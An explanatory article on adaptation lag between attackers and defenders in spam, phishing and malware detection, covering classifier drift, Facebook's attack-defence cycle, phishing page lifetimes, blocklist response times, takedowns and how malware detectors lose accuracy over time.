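# Adaptation Lag Between AI Attackers and AI Defenders

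## Detectors, drift and the cycle of attack and defence

Adaptation lag is the time between a change by one side of a contest and an effective response by the other. The term applies wherever people use automated systems to catch fraud, spam, malicious software (malware) or fake accounts, because the people responsible change their methods once they start getting caught. For example, when an email provider blocks a phishing message, one that tricks its reader into handing over a password, the senders reword it, the provider updates its filter, and the senders reword it again. One side is always behind, and the damage depends a good deal on how long it stays behind. Both sides now use large language models, AI systems that read and write text and code. Whether those models help attackers more than defenders depends partly on which steps of each side's response were already slow.

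### How a detector works

A detector is a program, usually a trained classifier, that decides whether a message, file, payment or account is malicious. Developers train it on past examples labelled "malicious" or "benign", then run it on new items. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) stress in their survey of the field, *Machine Learning (In) Security*, that a fair test uses only examples that appeared after the training data, because a real detector cannot be trained on future attacks.

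The early spam filter of the programmer Paul Graham is simple enough to work through by hand. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, starts by counting words. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 honest ones, its spam probability is

$$\frac{200/1000}{200/1000 + 3/500} = 0.971$$

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

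$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The filter treats any message that scores above 0.9 as spam. A message might contain only two telling words: "cash", at 0.971, and "offers", which scored 0.96 in Graham's earlier essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). The formula gives this message a score of 0.999, so it goes to the spam folder. Users supply the labels through two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam.

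A spam filter produces a false negative when it lets spam into the inbox and a false positive when it sends a legitimate message to the spam folder. Graham found that a crude rule, flagging every message with the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam with 1.2% false positives. The rule therefore missed 20.3% of the spam, which is its false negative rate.

Researchers often fold both errors into one number, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct:

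$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct alarms}}{2 \times \text{correct alarms} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

On Graham's two collections of about 4,000 messages each, the "click" rule would raise 3,188 correct alarms and 48 false ones and miss 812 spam messages, for an F1 of 0.88. If only one item in a hundred were malicious, the same rule would raise about 80 correct alarms and 119 false ones per 10,000 items, and its F1 would drop to 0.53. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different proportions of malicious items. F1 also treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which few users would accept. Graham thought losing a legitimate email was about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

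### Why detectors go out of date

In *Challenges Faced While Training an AI to Combat Abuse*, a post based on a 2018 talk, Bursztein contrasts detecting phishing pages with recognizing cats. Developers have to keep collecting phishing pages because the pages change so much. A classifier that tells cats from other animals needs only one collection of pictures, since cats will look much the same for centuries.

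Distribution shift is a mismatch between a detector's training data and the data it now receives. Concept drift is distribution shift that develops over time, whatever the cause. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Abrupt drift is the easiest to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026).

Papers differ in what they call drift. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026), a study of phishing detection, defines it as a change in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), where *x* is what the detector can see of a message and *y* is the message's true label. This distribution is the product of P(*x*) and P(*y*|*x*), and either can change. If more people write about cash but the same share of those messages is spam, only P(*x*) has changed, and the detector's old verdict on the word still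 holds. If a message about cash is now more likely to be honest, P(*y*|*x*) has changed and the old verdict is wrong. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which studies attacks in network traffic, uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(*y*|*x*) and calls a change in P(*x*) alone "data drift". P(*y*|*x*) can change while the incoming data look the same, which makes the change harder to see and more damaging.

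For adaptation lag, though, it matters more who caused the drift. Sometimes attackers cause it by evading the detector. Suppose spammers learn that "cash" gets their mail blocked and cut its use tenfold, to 20 messages in every 1,000. After retraining, the word's spam probability is 0.769. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), in this kind of drift only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the particular detector in use, and its purpose is to make that detector fail.

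Attackers also take up new goals, whether or not a filter is blocking them. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on spam as a research problem, recalls that words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam until a scam about money in a Nigerian bank account became common. In April 2003, a flood of spam advertised playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men. It soon ebbed, and few of its distinctive terms kept any predictive value. Malware also gains new functionality, which *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) names as a source of drift alongside obfuscation, the disguising of code.

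Honest behaviour also changes. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, points to harmless apps that gain new functions or switch to updated system interfaces. In the spam example, suppose shops begin to send cash-back offers, so that "cash" appears in 30 of 500 honest messages instead of 3. The word's spam probability falls to 0.769, the same as when spammers avoided it.

A detector's decline does not by itself show how fast attackers react. *SpamDam* (2024), for example, tested text-message spam detectors on messages that people had reported in later periods, and found that recall, the share of spam a detector catches, fell as the models aged. Recall counts only spam, so changes in honest messages cannot explain the fall. The cause could be deliberate evasion, or a turnover in scams that had nothing to do with filters.

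### The four-phase cycle

Evasion has a rhythm of its own, and the standard picture of it comes from Facebook. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the software that by March of that year was checking 25 billion user actions a day for signs of abuse. They draw the contest as a loop:

| Phase | Begins when | In control | Defender wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | the attacker launches | attacker | shorter |
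| Detect | the defender first detects the attack | attacker | shorter |
| Defence | the defender's response takes effect | defender | longer |
| Mutate | the attacker discovers the block | defender | longer |

The phase names can mislead. "Detect" is the period after the defender has spotted the attack but before anything stops it, while staff train a model or extend a list of bad links. The attacker is still in control because the messages get through. "Mutate" counts as the defender's phase, even though the attacker is doing the work, because nothing gets through in the meantime.

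Better user reports and anomaly detection shorten the Attack phase, and faster ways of building and releasing models shorten Detect. Facebook hid its responses to lengthen Defence: a suspected phishing account could still see its own messages, but the intended victims could not. To lengthen Mutate, the engineers favoured features that were hardest for attackers to change, such as network addresses rather than wording. Stein (2011) wrote in the slides *Protecting the Graph*, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!"

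In one early example of this loop, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, and a text filter caught them. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and varied their channels. Facebook responded by using users' spam reports, signs of obfuscation and network addresses. Its use of addresses forced the phishers to rent or build networks of infected machines. That attack eventually stopped, but similar ones continued. The security executive Zeltser concludes from the model in *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* that shortening the attacker's half of the loop usually raises the attacker's costs.

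The system's own builders wrote the paper, which gives no average length for any phase. Its one timeline is a graph of the phishing messages sent per hour in a coordinated campaign, on a scale that runs to 25,000. The campaign starts from a few accounts. Some recipients give up their passwords, their accounts start sending too, and within a couple of hours growth is exponential. The system detects the attack in hour 8 and responds at once, and the hourly count then falls as Facebook returns the stolen accounts to their owners. In this case the Attack phase lasted about eight hours, and the Detect phase took almost no time.

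### Where the time goes

An attack works throughout the Attack and Detect phases. These two phases form the exposure window, and its length is the defender's adaptation lag. The attacker's lag is the combined length of the Defence and Mutate phases.

Defenders first have to notice that an attack has changed. Bursztein suggests watching for a spike in user reports or a drop in the number of attacks detected, though a drop can also mean that the attackers have gone elsewhere. At Facebook, the delay in getting data depended on what the engineers wanted to count. A simple counter, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complex records about links and network addresses took 5 to 10 seconds. Figures based on a whole day's posts, such as the number of different users who had shared a link, could be a day old. The engineers accepted the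 slow figures because attackers found them harder to adapt to.

Waiting for labels also adds to the lag. Graham's filter gives a word without a record a spam probability of 0.4, and it disregards a word until it has occurred about five times. If the senders of the "cash" message replace both of its telling words with words new to the filter, the score drops from 0.999 to 0.31 and the message reaches the inbox. Copies keep getting through until the user has marked several as spam. After that the trick can backfire, because an odd spelling that no legitimate sender uses is stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word.

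Few other fields get reliable labels so quickly. The wait for one, known as verification latency, can last weeks for malware. Meta AI's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) said that collecting and labelling enough examples of a new kind of harmful content took several months, and reported that a model needing few or no examples had cut the response to weeks. These are the company's own round figures, and they cover new topics, such as misleading claims about vaccines, as well as deliberate evasion. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) reports that a language model in Gmail reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam a day than before. That figure measures volume and doesn't show how much the model shortens the response.

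Once the defender has labels, it retrains, often through active learning, in which experts label selected new samples for the next round of training. Deployment comes last and can be slow. At Facebook, adding a new feature once meant writing code, reviewing it, testing it and pushing it to thousands of machines. The engineers designed a small programming language, FXL, to load new features into running services without a restart.

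After a block, an attacker must learn of it, build a variant and launch it. Defenders can slow the learning by hiding their responses, and slow the building by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change. A launch needs fresh supplies, such as unused web addresses or hijacked accounts, and attackers use hijacked accounts carefully because they carry their owners' good reputations. But the steps can happen in a different order. *Trident* (2026), which presents a malware detector that uses language models, cites research showing that malware developers often check early versions against public scanning services and revise them before release. These developers learn what gets detected and build a variant in private, so the defender gets no quiet period while they adapt.

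The two lags together determine the share of time an attack works. If the defender needs *D* hours to respond and the attacker needs *A* hours to return, that share is *D*/(*D* + *A*). When *D* is 8 and *A* is 16, the share is one third. Halving only the attacker's lag raises it to one half. Halving both lags leaves it at one third, which might suggest that a technology that speeds up both sides equally would change nothing.

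### How delay becomes harm

That inference fails because the number of new victims per hour is not constant. Suppose an attack spreads as the phishing campaign on Facebook did, with 10 victims in the first hour and twice as many in each hour after. It has 2,550 victims by the end of hour 8 and gains another 2,560 in the ninth hour alone. Stein and colleagues had this kind of growth in mind when they preferred responding today with 2% false positives, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to responding tomorrow with 1%, when it affects 100,000.

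Many campaigns instead claim most of their victims at the start. Suppose the "cash" message goes out all at once and would eventually fool 1,000 people, half of them in the first hour and half of the remainder in each later hour. Blocking it after one hour spares 500 people, after three hours 125, and after eight hours 4. Speed matters more than accuracy in this example. A filter built quickly that stops 80% of the messages from the end of the first hour spares 400 people, while a more accurate one that stops 99% from the end of the third hour spares 124.

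Halving both lags, from 8 and 16 hours to 4 and 8, lets the attacker complete two rounds a day instead of one. For the attack that doubles every hour, daily victims fall from 2,550 to 300, because the defender cuts off each round earlier in its growth. For the attack that starts with a blast, daily victims rise from 996 to 1,875, provided each round finds new people to fool.

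## How quickly attackers change after they are blocked

Hardly anyone has timed an attacker's adaptation lag directly, because defenders can see when a new version of an attack arrives but not when the attackers noticed that the old one had failed. Most researchers instead measure how long a phishing page, a batch of email or a malware operation lasts, and infer from that how quickly attackers adapt. This inference is shaky because attackers also stop when they have got what they wanted.

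### The life of a phishing page

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed timeline of phishing. Many fake login pages load logos, fonts or scripts from the website of the company they imitate, or send victims to the real site afterwards. In both cases, the company's servers log a request with the time and the address of the phishing page. The researchers worked with a large financial services company and searched its logs from October 2018 to September 2019 for requests tied to known phishing addresses. Cookies from earlier visits to the real site showed which requests came from the company's customers.

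The logs covered 404,628 phishing addresses and 4.8 million events from known customers. The paper's abstract gives the 4.8 million as victims, but its data table counts events, and one person could cause several. The company kept the number of people confidential. At least 7.4% of the known customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after visiting the phishing page.

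The researchers based the timeline only on customers whose accounts were later broken into or defrauded. It runs from the first victim's visit to a phishing page to the last victim's visit. A page counts as detected once its address appears in either of two lists of reported phishing pages, one run by the industry and one by the company.

| Average time since the first victim's visit | Event |
|---|---|
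| 1 hour before | someone, probably the attacker, tests the page |
| 8 hours 44 minutes | detection; 63% of victims have already visited |
| about 10 hours | browser warnings have cut the attack's success by 28% |
| about 11 hours | the cut reaches 56% |
| about 16 hours | the cut passes 90% and levels off |
| 21 hours 10 minutes | last victim's visit |

In terms of Facebook's four-phase cycle, the Attack phase lasted almost nine hours and the Detect phase up to seven more. About 37% of victims arrived after detection. Reports from the public would not have eliminated this delay, because the first complaint about a phishing email reached the company an average of 9.6 hours after the mailing began.

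These averages cover one brand, and only the 39% of its known phishing hosts that left traces in its logs. The researchers looked only at the week before and the week after each report, which keeps long-lived pages from raising the average. The average time from first to last victim was 21 hours for a page but 13.55 days when pages were grouped by domain name, so a domain typically kept catching victims long after a single page had stopped.

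The top 10% of these domains accounted for 89% of the events from known customers, and the top twenty campaigns alone accounted for 24%. Some of the twenty were large because they lasted a long time, and others because they drew many events quickly. The largest stayed active for 259 days on a hijacked website and drew about 560 events a day, while another drew nearly 50,000 in a single day. Nine of the twenty ended within six days, before a defence that needs a week of data could respond.

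### Blocklists and replacement pages

A browser blocklist is a list of known phishing addresses that the browser checks before it opens a page. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly the main blocklists respond to reports of phishing pages. In six rounds over nine months of 2019 and early 2020, they put 2,862 harmless copies of PayPal's login page online, reported them, and checked at least every ten minutes for a week whether browsers showed warnings. The timing starts with the report, so it leaves out the hours that a real phishing page spends undiscovered.

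Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox, caught 93% of the plain copies on desktop computers, typically in 56 minutes. Microsoft's SmartScreen caught as many but took nearly three hours. On phones, Chrome and Safari warned about only 58% of the same pages. A defence can slow down or miss more without any change by attackers. Google's median time varied between 44 and 86 minutes over the six rounds, with no trend. In September 2019 its coverage dropped to 65%, apparently because PayPal's own system for checking reported pages had broken down, and PayPal repaired it after hearing from the researchers.

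Disguised pages took much longer to block. Google needed up to three hours to list pages behind a redirecting link, and it never listed some of the more elaborate designs during the week. Few real PayPal phishing pages escaped for long. Of 4,393 addresses, 183 were still missing from the blocklists two hours after a report. But a small share of pages attracts most of the victims, so those 183 may matter more than the rest.

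In one experiment, PhishTime reused domains whose phishing pages had already been reported, putting new pages on them at new addresses as a returning attacker might. Google's blocklist took a little over two hours to add the new pages, compared with nearly three hours for the earlier ones. Only 4.3% of the new addresses triggered a warning from the start. Blocklist operators have a reason to be cautious about blocking whole domains, because many phishing pages are on hijacked websites that also carry their owners' content.

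While studying the largest phishing campaigns, Oest and colleagues reported the pages by hand to blocklists and hosting companies. By the time an address was added to a blocklist, the phishers had moved to another address on the same server. An attacker who has a replacement ready before the block arrives has zero lag, so the attack continues without interruption.

The top twenty campaigns they list used a median of roughly two new addresses a day, calculated by dividing each campaign's reported addresses by its length in days. The rates ranged from one a week to more than a dozen a day. These figures overstate how often phishers reacted to blocks, because eight of the twenty sites generated a separate address for each visitor. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case, a phishing campaign against Instagram users in which the attackers changed the destination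 of their links nine times within 24 hours.

### Do the older figures still hold?

Later measurements of phishing lifetimes range from hours to weeks, mostly because the studies time different intervals. TechRadar's *One-third of phishing pages only stay active for a day* reports on 5,307 pages that the security company Kaspersky followed in the summer of 2021. Lee and colleagues revisited 286,237 addresses every half hour over five months. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how old phishing domains were when they appeared on a blocklist.

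| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oest and colleagues, 2018–19 data | first victim's visit | last victim's visit | mean 21 hours |
| Kaspersky, in TechRadar | monitoring begins | page goes offline | median 94 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | address enters an industry list | page fails three checks in a row | median 5.5 hours, mean 54 hours |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | someone registers the domain | a blocklist catches it | median 16.3 days |

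The 16.3-day figure applies to domains that phishers registered themselves, and some may have sat unused for most of that time. The median for hijacked domains was 86 days, but that includes time when the rightful owner still controlled the domain.

Lee's figures are best compared with the second half of the Sunrise timeline, since both begin at detection. In the Sunrise data, from 2018–19, the last victim arrived about twelve hours after detection. In Lee's newer data, half the pages were offline within five and a half hours. These figures are reasonably consistent, although a page can stay online long after people stop visiting it. Lee's mean of 54 hours is raised by a long tail of pages that stayed online much longer, and it is only a rough guide. The paper's separate means for pages that Google listed and pages that it did not imply an overall mean nearer 40 hours.

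How long a page lasts also varies with the brand it imitates. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median life of 1.76 hours after detection, and those imitating Facebook 8.68 hours. This is partly why Lee and colleagues object to the 21-hour figure, which comes from one company's customers and from pages that loaded material from that company. They cite research showing that most phishing pages do not do this. Their own data cannot replace the figure because they did not observe victims. In April 2026, *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* still cited PhishTime for the claim that phishing domains often survive less than 24 hours before someone blocks them. PhishTime reported an average life of about 17 hours, but this was for 96 pages that went offline without any blocklist catching them.

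Blocklist coverage seems to have changed more than page lifetimes. PhishTime found that Google's list caught 98% of the test pages that its researchers had reported only to the industry group whose list Lee and colleagues later used. Lee and colleagues found only 18.4% of their addresses on Google's list, and Google added 84% of those after the page had gone, so it listed about 3% of the pages while they were still up. Coverage may have really declined, or the organisations may have changed how they share data. The difference may also come from the methods, since PhishTime watched real browsers while Lee and colleagues compared addresses with a downloaded, scrambled copy of Google's list.

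If the 3% is roughly right, most of these phishers were not reacting to Google's block when their pages disappeared. Two thirds of the failures that Lee and colleagues classified came from domain names that no longer led anywhere, and another 27% from missing pages. A hosting company, a domain registrar or the phisher can cause either. Pages that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with about two hours for those that changed once. Lee and colleagues conclude that changing the look helps a page survive, but the comparison doesn't show this, because a crawler that visits every half hour needs at least 50 hours to see 100 changes, and shorter-lived pages could not have reached that count.

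### New messages and old tricks

Phishing emails change faster than the pages they link to. Bursztein and Oliveira (2019), in *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them*, reported that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocked were variations it had never seen before, at a time when it was blocking more than 100 million a day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, Bursztein explained in a talk that the senders had only tweaked these messages so that they were no longer identical to earlier ones, not changed them radically. Attachments showed similar turnover, with Google Cloud's *Protecting businesses against cyber threats during COVID-19 and beyond* reporting that 63% of blocked malicious documents differed from one day to the next.

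These percentages don't measure how quickly attackers react to being blocked, because a sender with suitable software can vary every copy before sending the first one. They also describe messages that Gmail caught, so being new was not enough to get those messages past the filter. They do show that a filter needs to recognise more than exact copies of known attacks.

The measured length of a campaign depends heavily on how similar two messages must be to count as part of the same campaign. In the same talk, Bursztein said that a "boutique" campaign lasted about seven minutes from first sighting and a bulk campaign 13 hours. Many campaigns went to only a few dozen people, so seven minutes may just be how long they took to send. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) grouped 1.2 billion malicious Gmail messages from April to August 2020 by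 similarity of content. It found that 89% of malware campaigns lasted a single day and that the median phishing campaign lasted three days or less. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) identified 38 campaigns in an organisation's mail that lasted 150 days on average. Some emails disappeared and came back five or six weeks later, slightly altered.

Simoiu and colleagues think the short campaigns are probably a response to detection, with senders reconfiguring before filters catch up. They did not test this, and there are possible explanations that don't involve filters. In Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a spam analyst noted that bursts of spam promoting a stock usually lasted about a week. The analyst guessed that by then the spammers had sold their shares or their rental of a network of infected computers had run out.

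The techniques behind the messages change much more slowly than the wording. Pu and Webb tracked individual spam tricks over several years using SpamAssassin, a filter that runs many tests on each message and adds up the points. They classed some tricks as extinct and others as co-existing with the filter, meaning that spammers kept using them although SpamAssassin could recognise them. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, formally defined these categories and repeated the analysis on 169,274 spam emails collected over five years.

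Co-existence makes sense because a recognised trick only adds points to a message's spam score. A message can contain the trick and still stay below the threshold, and many mailboxes had weaker filters or none. A spammer who sees enough mail getting through has little reason to rebuild the software that writes it. The method's fixed set of tests can show old tricks dying out, but it cannot detect new ones that nobody has written a test for. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, analysed 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 using statistical methods that do not depend on one filter's list of known tricks.

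### After a takedown

A blocklist entry blocks one phishing address, while a takedown tries to disrupt the whole operation. Takedowns can involve seizing servers, arresting operators or redirecting traffic from infected computers to servers that the authorities control (sinkholing). *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examined three malware operations before and after takedowns in late 2015. It used data from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, which recorded the files that reached each computer and where they came from, on one day a week for a year.

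| Operation | Action against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dridex, which stole banking details | 60-day sinkhole, October to December 2015 | downloads and servers increased during the action; server use peaked in late February and then declined |
| Dorkbot, a family of worms | sinkhole and seizure, early December 2015 | a sharp, brief drop in server activity and no visible lasting effect |
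| Upatre, which installed other malware | arrests and seizure against its partner Dyre, November 2015 | a fall over about six weeks; a move to new kinds of domain from mid-April 2016 |

Dridex is harder to explain because its operators expanded while the authorities were acting against them, adding servers in the United States and Britain, the two countries leading the action. Ife and colleagues consider whether this was retaliation, but also consider the simpler possibility that the sinkhole targeted the servers that controlled infected machines and not the ones that delivered new copies of the malware. Police had also arrested one of the operators in August, which gave the others warning.

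The five months between the arrests and Upatre's new domains are at best an upper limit on the adaptation lag, because nobody knows when its operators began to rebuild or whether the arrests prompted them to. Dorkbot's operators had begun rotating between servers before the takedown, and they replaced almost all of their malware files every week throughout the year, whether or not police were acting against them. Weekly samples are also too infrequent to show a recovery that took two days.

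The paper offers its explanations of the causes only as speculation. With three operations and no comparison group, coincidence is hard to rule out, especially since malware activity varies widely on its own. In the Gmail data of Simoiu and colleagues, malicious attachments stayed below 500,000 a week until late July 2020. Then Emotet, a single network of infected machines, resumed activity after a break, and the weekly count reached 224 million.

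A study by Edwards and colleagues (2015), summarised by Ife and colleagues, provides better evidence of cause. It modelled the spam leaving each internet provider as a function of outside conditions and every takedown in the period, so that ordinary fluctuations would not be counted as effects of a takedown. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and the effects lasted longest when the authorities seized equipment. Six weeks is probably the best available estimate of how quickly a spam business recovers from a serious disruption, though it measures the recovery of total spam volume, and rivals may have taken over some of the lost trade.

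Ife and colleagues also describe Clayton's study of the 2008 shutdown of McColo, a hosting company. Spam at a medium-sized British provider fell significantly, but some of the provider's spam detection methods then became less effective. Removing one group of spammers had changed the mix of mail reaching the filters.

Companies see smaller versions of this after ordinary blocks. An engineer on Facebook's anti-spam team, looking back on 2011, wrote that attackers often reacted to new protections quickly, "sometimes within hours". Changing methods took longer. In May of that year, spammers were persuading users to paste harmful code into their own browsers. Facebook blocked this well enough that, months later, the spammers switched to malicious browser extensions, which involved "a lot more friction" because victims had to install them. Other attackers move to easier targets. Google, in a post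 quoted by Phishing Tackle, said that as its detection improved, a group hijacking video channels moved from Gmail to other email providers. These are the companies' own accounts of their successes, but unlike lifetime statistics, they describe the order of events.

### Why attackers keep the costly parts

A block usually affects one component of an attack, and the attacker only has to replace that component. This is worthwhile if the replacement will earn more than it costs before the next block. Suppose a phishing page earns $100 before blocklists catch it. A new address on the same server costs nothing, and a new domain at $10 still leaves a profit. A new $500 phishing kit, the ready-made software that produces the fake site, would lose money if the phisher used it for only one page. Over fifty pages, it costs $10 a page, so the phisher keeps the kit and changes the address.

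This explains Stein's remark at Facebook that links are cheap and text is cheaper. It also explains why the measured times range from hours to change an address to months to change a delivery system. Spammers who sell goods also depend on payment processing and merchant bank accounts, which they cannot replace by editing a line of text.

In an earlier study by Han and colleagues, attackers installed 643 phishing kits on a decoy server, and the kits were active for less than ten days. But the same components turn up again in other kits. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) traces features that recur across kits from 2020 to 2023, which defenders can use to recognise pages built with the same kit. Of the 183 real phishing pages that outlasted PhishTime's two-hour limit, at least 42 shared a domain with another phishing page.

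*PhishLumos* (2025) exploits this reuse to trace phishing campaigns automatically. It starts from a single phishing address and writes rules that match the rest of the campaign. In the median case, the rules covered every address already known to belong to the campaign. They also found 77,391 new addresses, 80.5% of which were later flagged as malicious by at least one security engine. This suggests that most of these phishers had left something in common between their pages. The result may make the method look better than it is, because researchers can only assign an address to a campaign if they have spotted a link between them, so a phisher who replaced everything at once would look like a new attacker.

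## How quickly malware detectors lose accuracy

The lifetimes of phishing pages and spam campaigns give only a rough idea of how fast attackers adapt, so some researchers measure how fast detectors lose accuracy. They train a detector once, never update it, and test it on progressively newer attacks. Malware suits this test because public archives hold millions of dated files. The decline in accuracy measures the attackers' speed only indirectly, and its size depends partly on how researchers choose their test files.

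### Why random splits flatter a detector

The usual test for a classifier is ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the data, splits it into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used as the test set. This works well for pictures of cats, but with malware collected over several years, it means a detector trains on files from 2016 and is tested on files from 2014.

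Shuffling the files before dividing them into training and test sets gives the detector information it could never have in real use. Malware comes in families, groups of files that descend from the same code, and a detector trained on one member can often recognise the rest. After a shuffle, almost every family has a member in the training set, whereas in real use new families appear that the detector was not trained on. Dates can also leak information when the harmless and malicious files come from different years. If the harmless apps are newer, the detector can learn to classify any app that uses a recent Android function as safe, because it is in effect estimating the app's age.

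In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how malware detectors lose accuracy over time, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested Drebin, which looks at features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation, but only 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. A second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

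They proposed three constraints for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test data must match its share in the real world.

For Android, they set the malware share at 10% because published estimates ranged from 6% to about 19%. The third constraint matters because F1 depends on the share of malware, as it did for Graham's "click" rule. A version of Drebin trained on 90% malware had an F1 of 0.45 when malware made up 10% of the test set and 0.94 when it made up 90%.

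### Area Under Time

One F1 score for a two-year test hides when the decline happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore divide the test into equal periods, usually months, and calculate F1 for each. They summarise the results as the Area Under Time, or AUT:

$$\text{AUT}(F_1, N) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{F_1(k+1) + F_1(k)}{2}$$

Here *N* is the number of periods and *F*₁(*k*) is the score in period *k*. Suppose a detector scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months. The first two scores average 0.7 and the last two average 0.5, so the AUT is 0.6. A detector with a perfect score in every month would have an AUT of 1.

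Studies of decay use AUT, but it measures average performance and gives little information about the decline. A detector whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8 would have the same AUT, 0.6, as one whose score stayed at 0.6.

AUT also doesn't account for how many files each month contains. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object to this in *EXE-Bench* and weight each period's F1 by its number of files. If the three months in the example had 100, 100 and 1,800 files, the weighted score would be 0.43. The weighted score better reflects a detector's performance on a typical file and keeps a month with a handful of files from distorting the result, but one month of heavy collecting can dominate it.

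### Four years without an update

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, of which 26,387 were malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus products. They counted an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three.

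Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, scored 0.85 and 0.84 in ten-fold cross-validation. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on each month of the following four years, their AUTs (area under time, a summary of performance over the whole test period) were 0.50 and 0.49.

| Test year | Drebin, AUT | DeepDrebin, AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
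| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The decline was uneven. Drebin scored about 0.75 for the first nine months, then slid to 0.50 by early 2016 and 0.31 by early 2017. It rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and fell to 0.14 in the last quarter. The brief recovery of a model nearly four years old is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers were steadily learning to beat this kind of detector. Kan and colleagues leave the causes of such swings to later work.

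Most of the lost accuracy came from missed malware. Averaged over the 48 months, 75% of Drebin's alarms were correct, but it caught only 39% of the malware. False alarms also increased, from 596 in the first two test years to 2,605 in the last two, though the two halves may not contain equal numbers of apps. In the 2018 paper, the neural network seemed to lose accuracy more slowly than the older methods, but with two more years of data, it outperformed Drebin only in 2016.

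Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDFs than in Android malware. For Windows, they used EMBER, a public dataset that describes programs by features such as their headers and text strings. A detector trained on the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over its first 24 months. For malicious PDFs, the AUT was 0.97. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format hardly changes at all.

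This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The PDF test covered only ten weeks of 2012, which the researchers acknowledge may be too short for drift to show. In the Windows test, a file had to be flagged by 40 antivirus products to count as malware, ten times the threshold for Android. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) warns that leaving out files on which antivirus products disagree removes the hardest cases and inflates accuracy. The Windows detector's one clear drop came in January 2018, but EMBER's creators had deliberately put malware that was harder to detect into the 2018 part of the dataset, so at least some of that drop reflects their choice of files.

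### A longer record from Android

The longest test so far uses *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. It uses the same kind of features as Drebin and the same rule of four antivirus products. The researchers trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for the first test. The results below are for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

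| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The starting score is probably a little too high because the December 2013 apps predate eleven months of the training data, which breaks TESSERACT's first constraint.

Scores also varied widely from year to year, which the averages obscure. For 2016–2017 the standard deviation is 28 points, nearly all of it from the gap between the two years. The mean and standard deviation imply an F1 of roughly 88 in 2016 and 31 in 2017, so the detector still worked fairly well in its second year and then failed abruptly. Scores were higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, then dropped sharply again in 2024.

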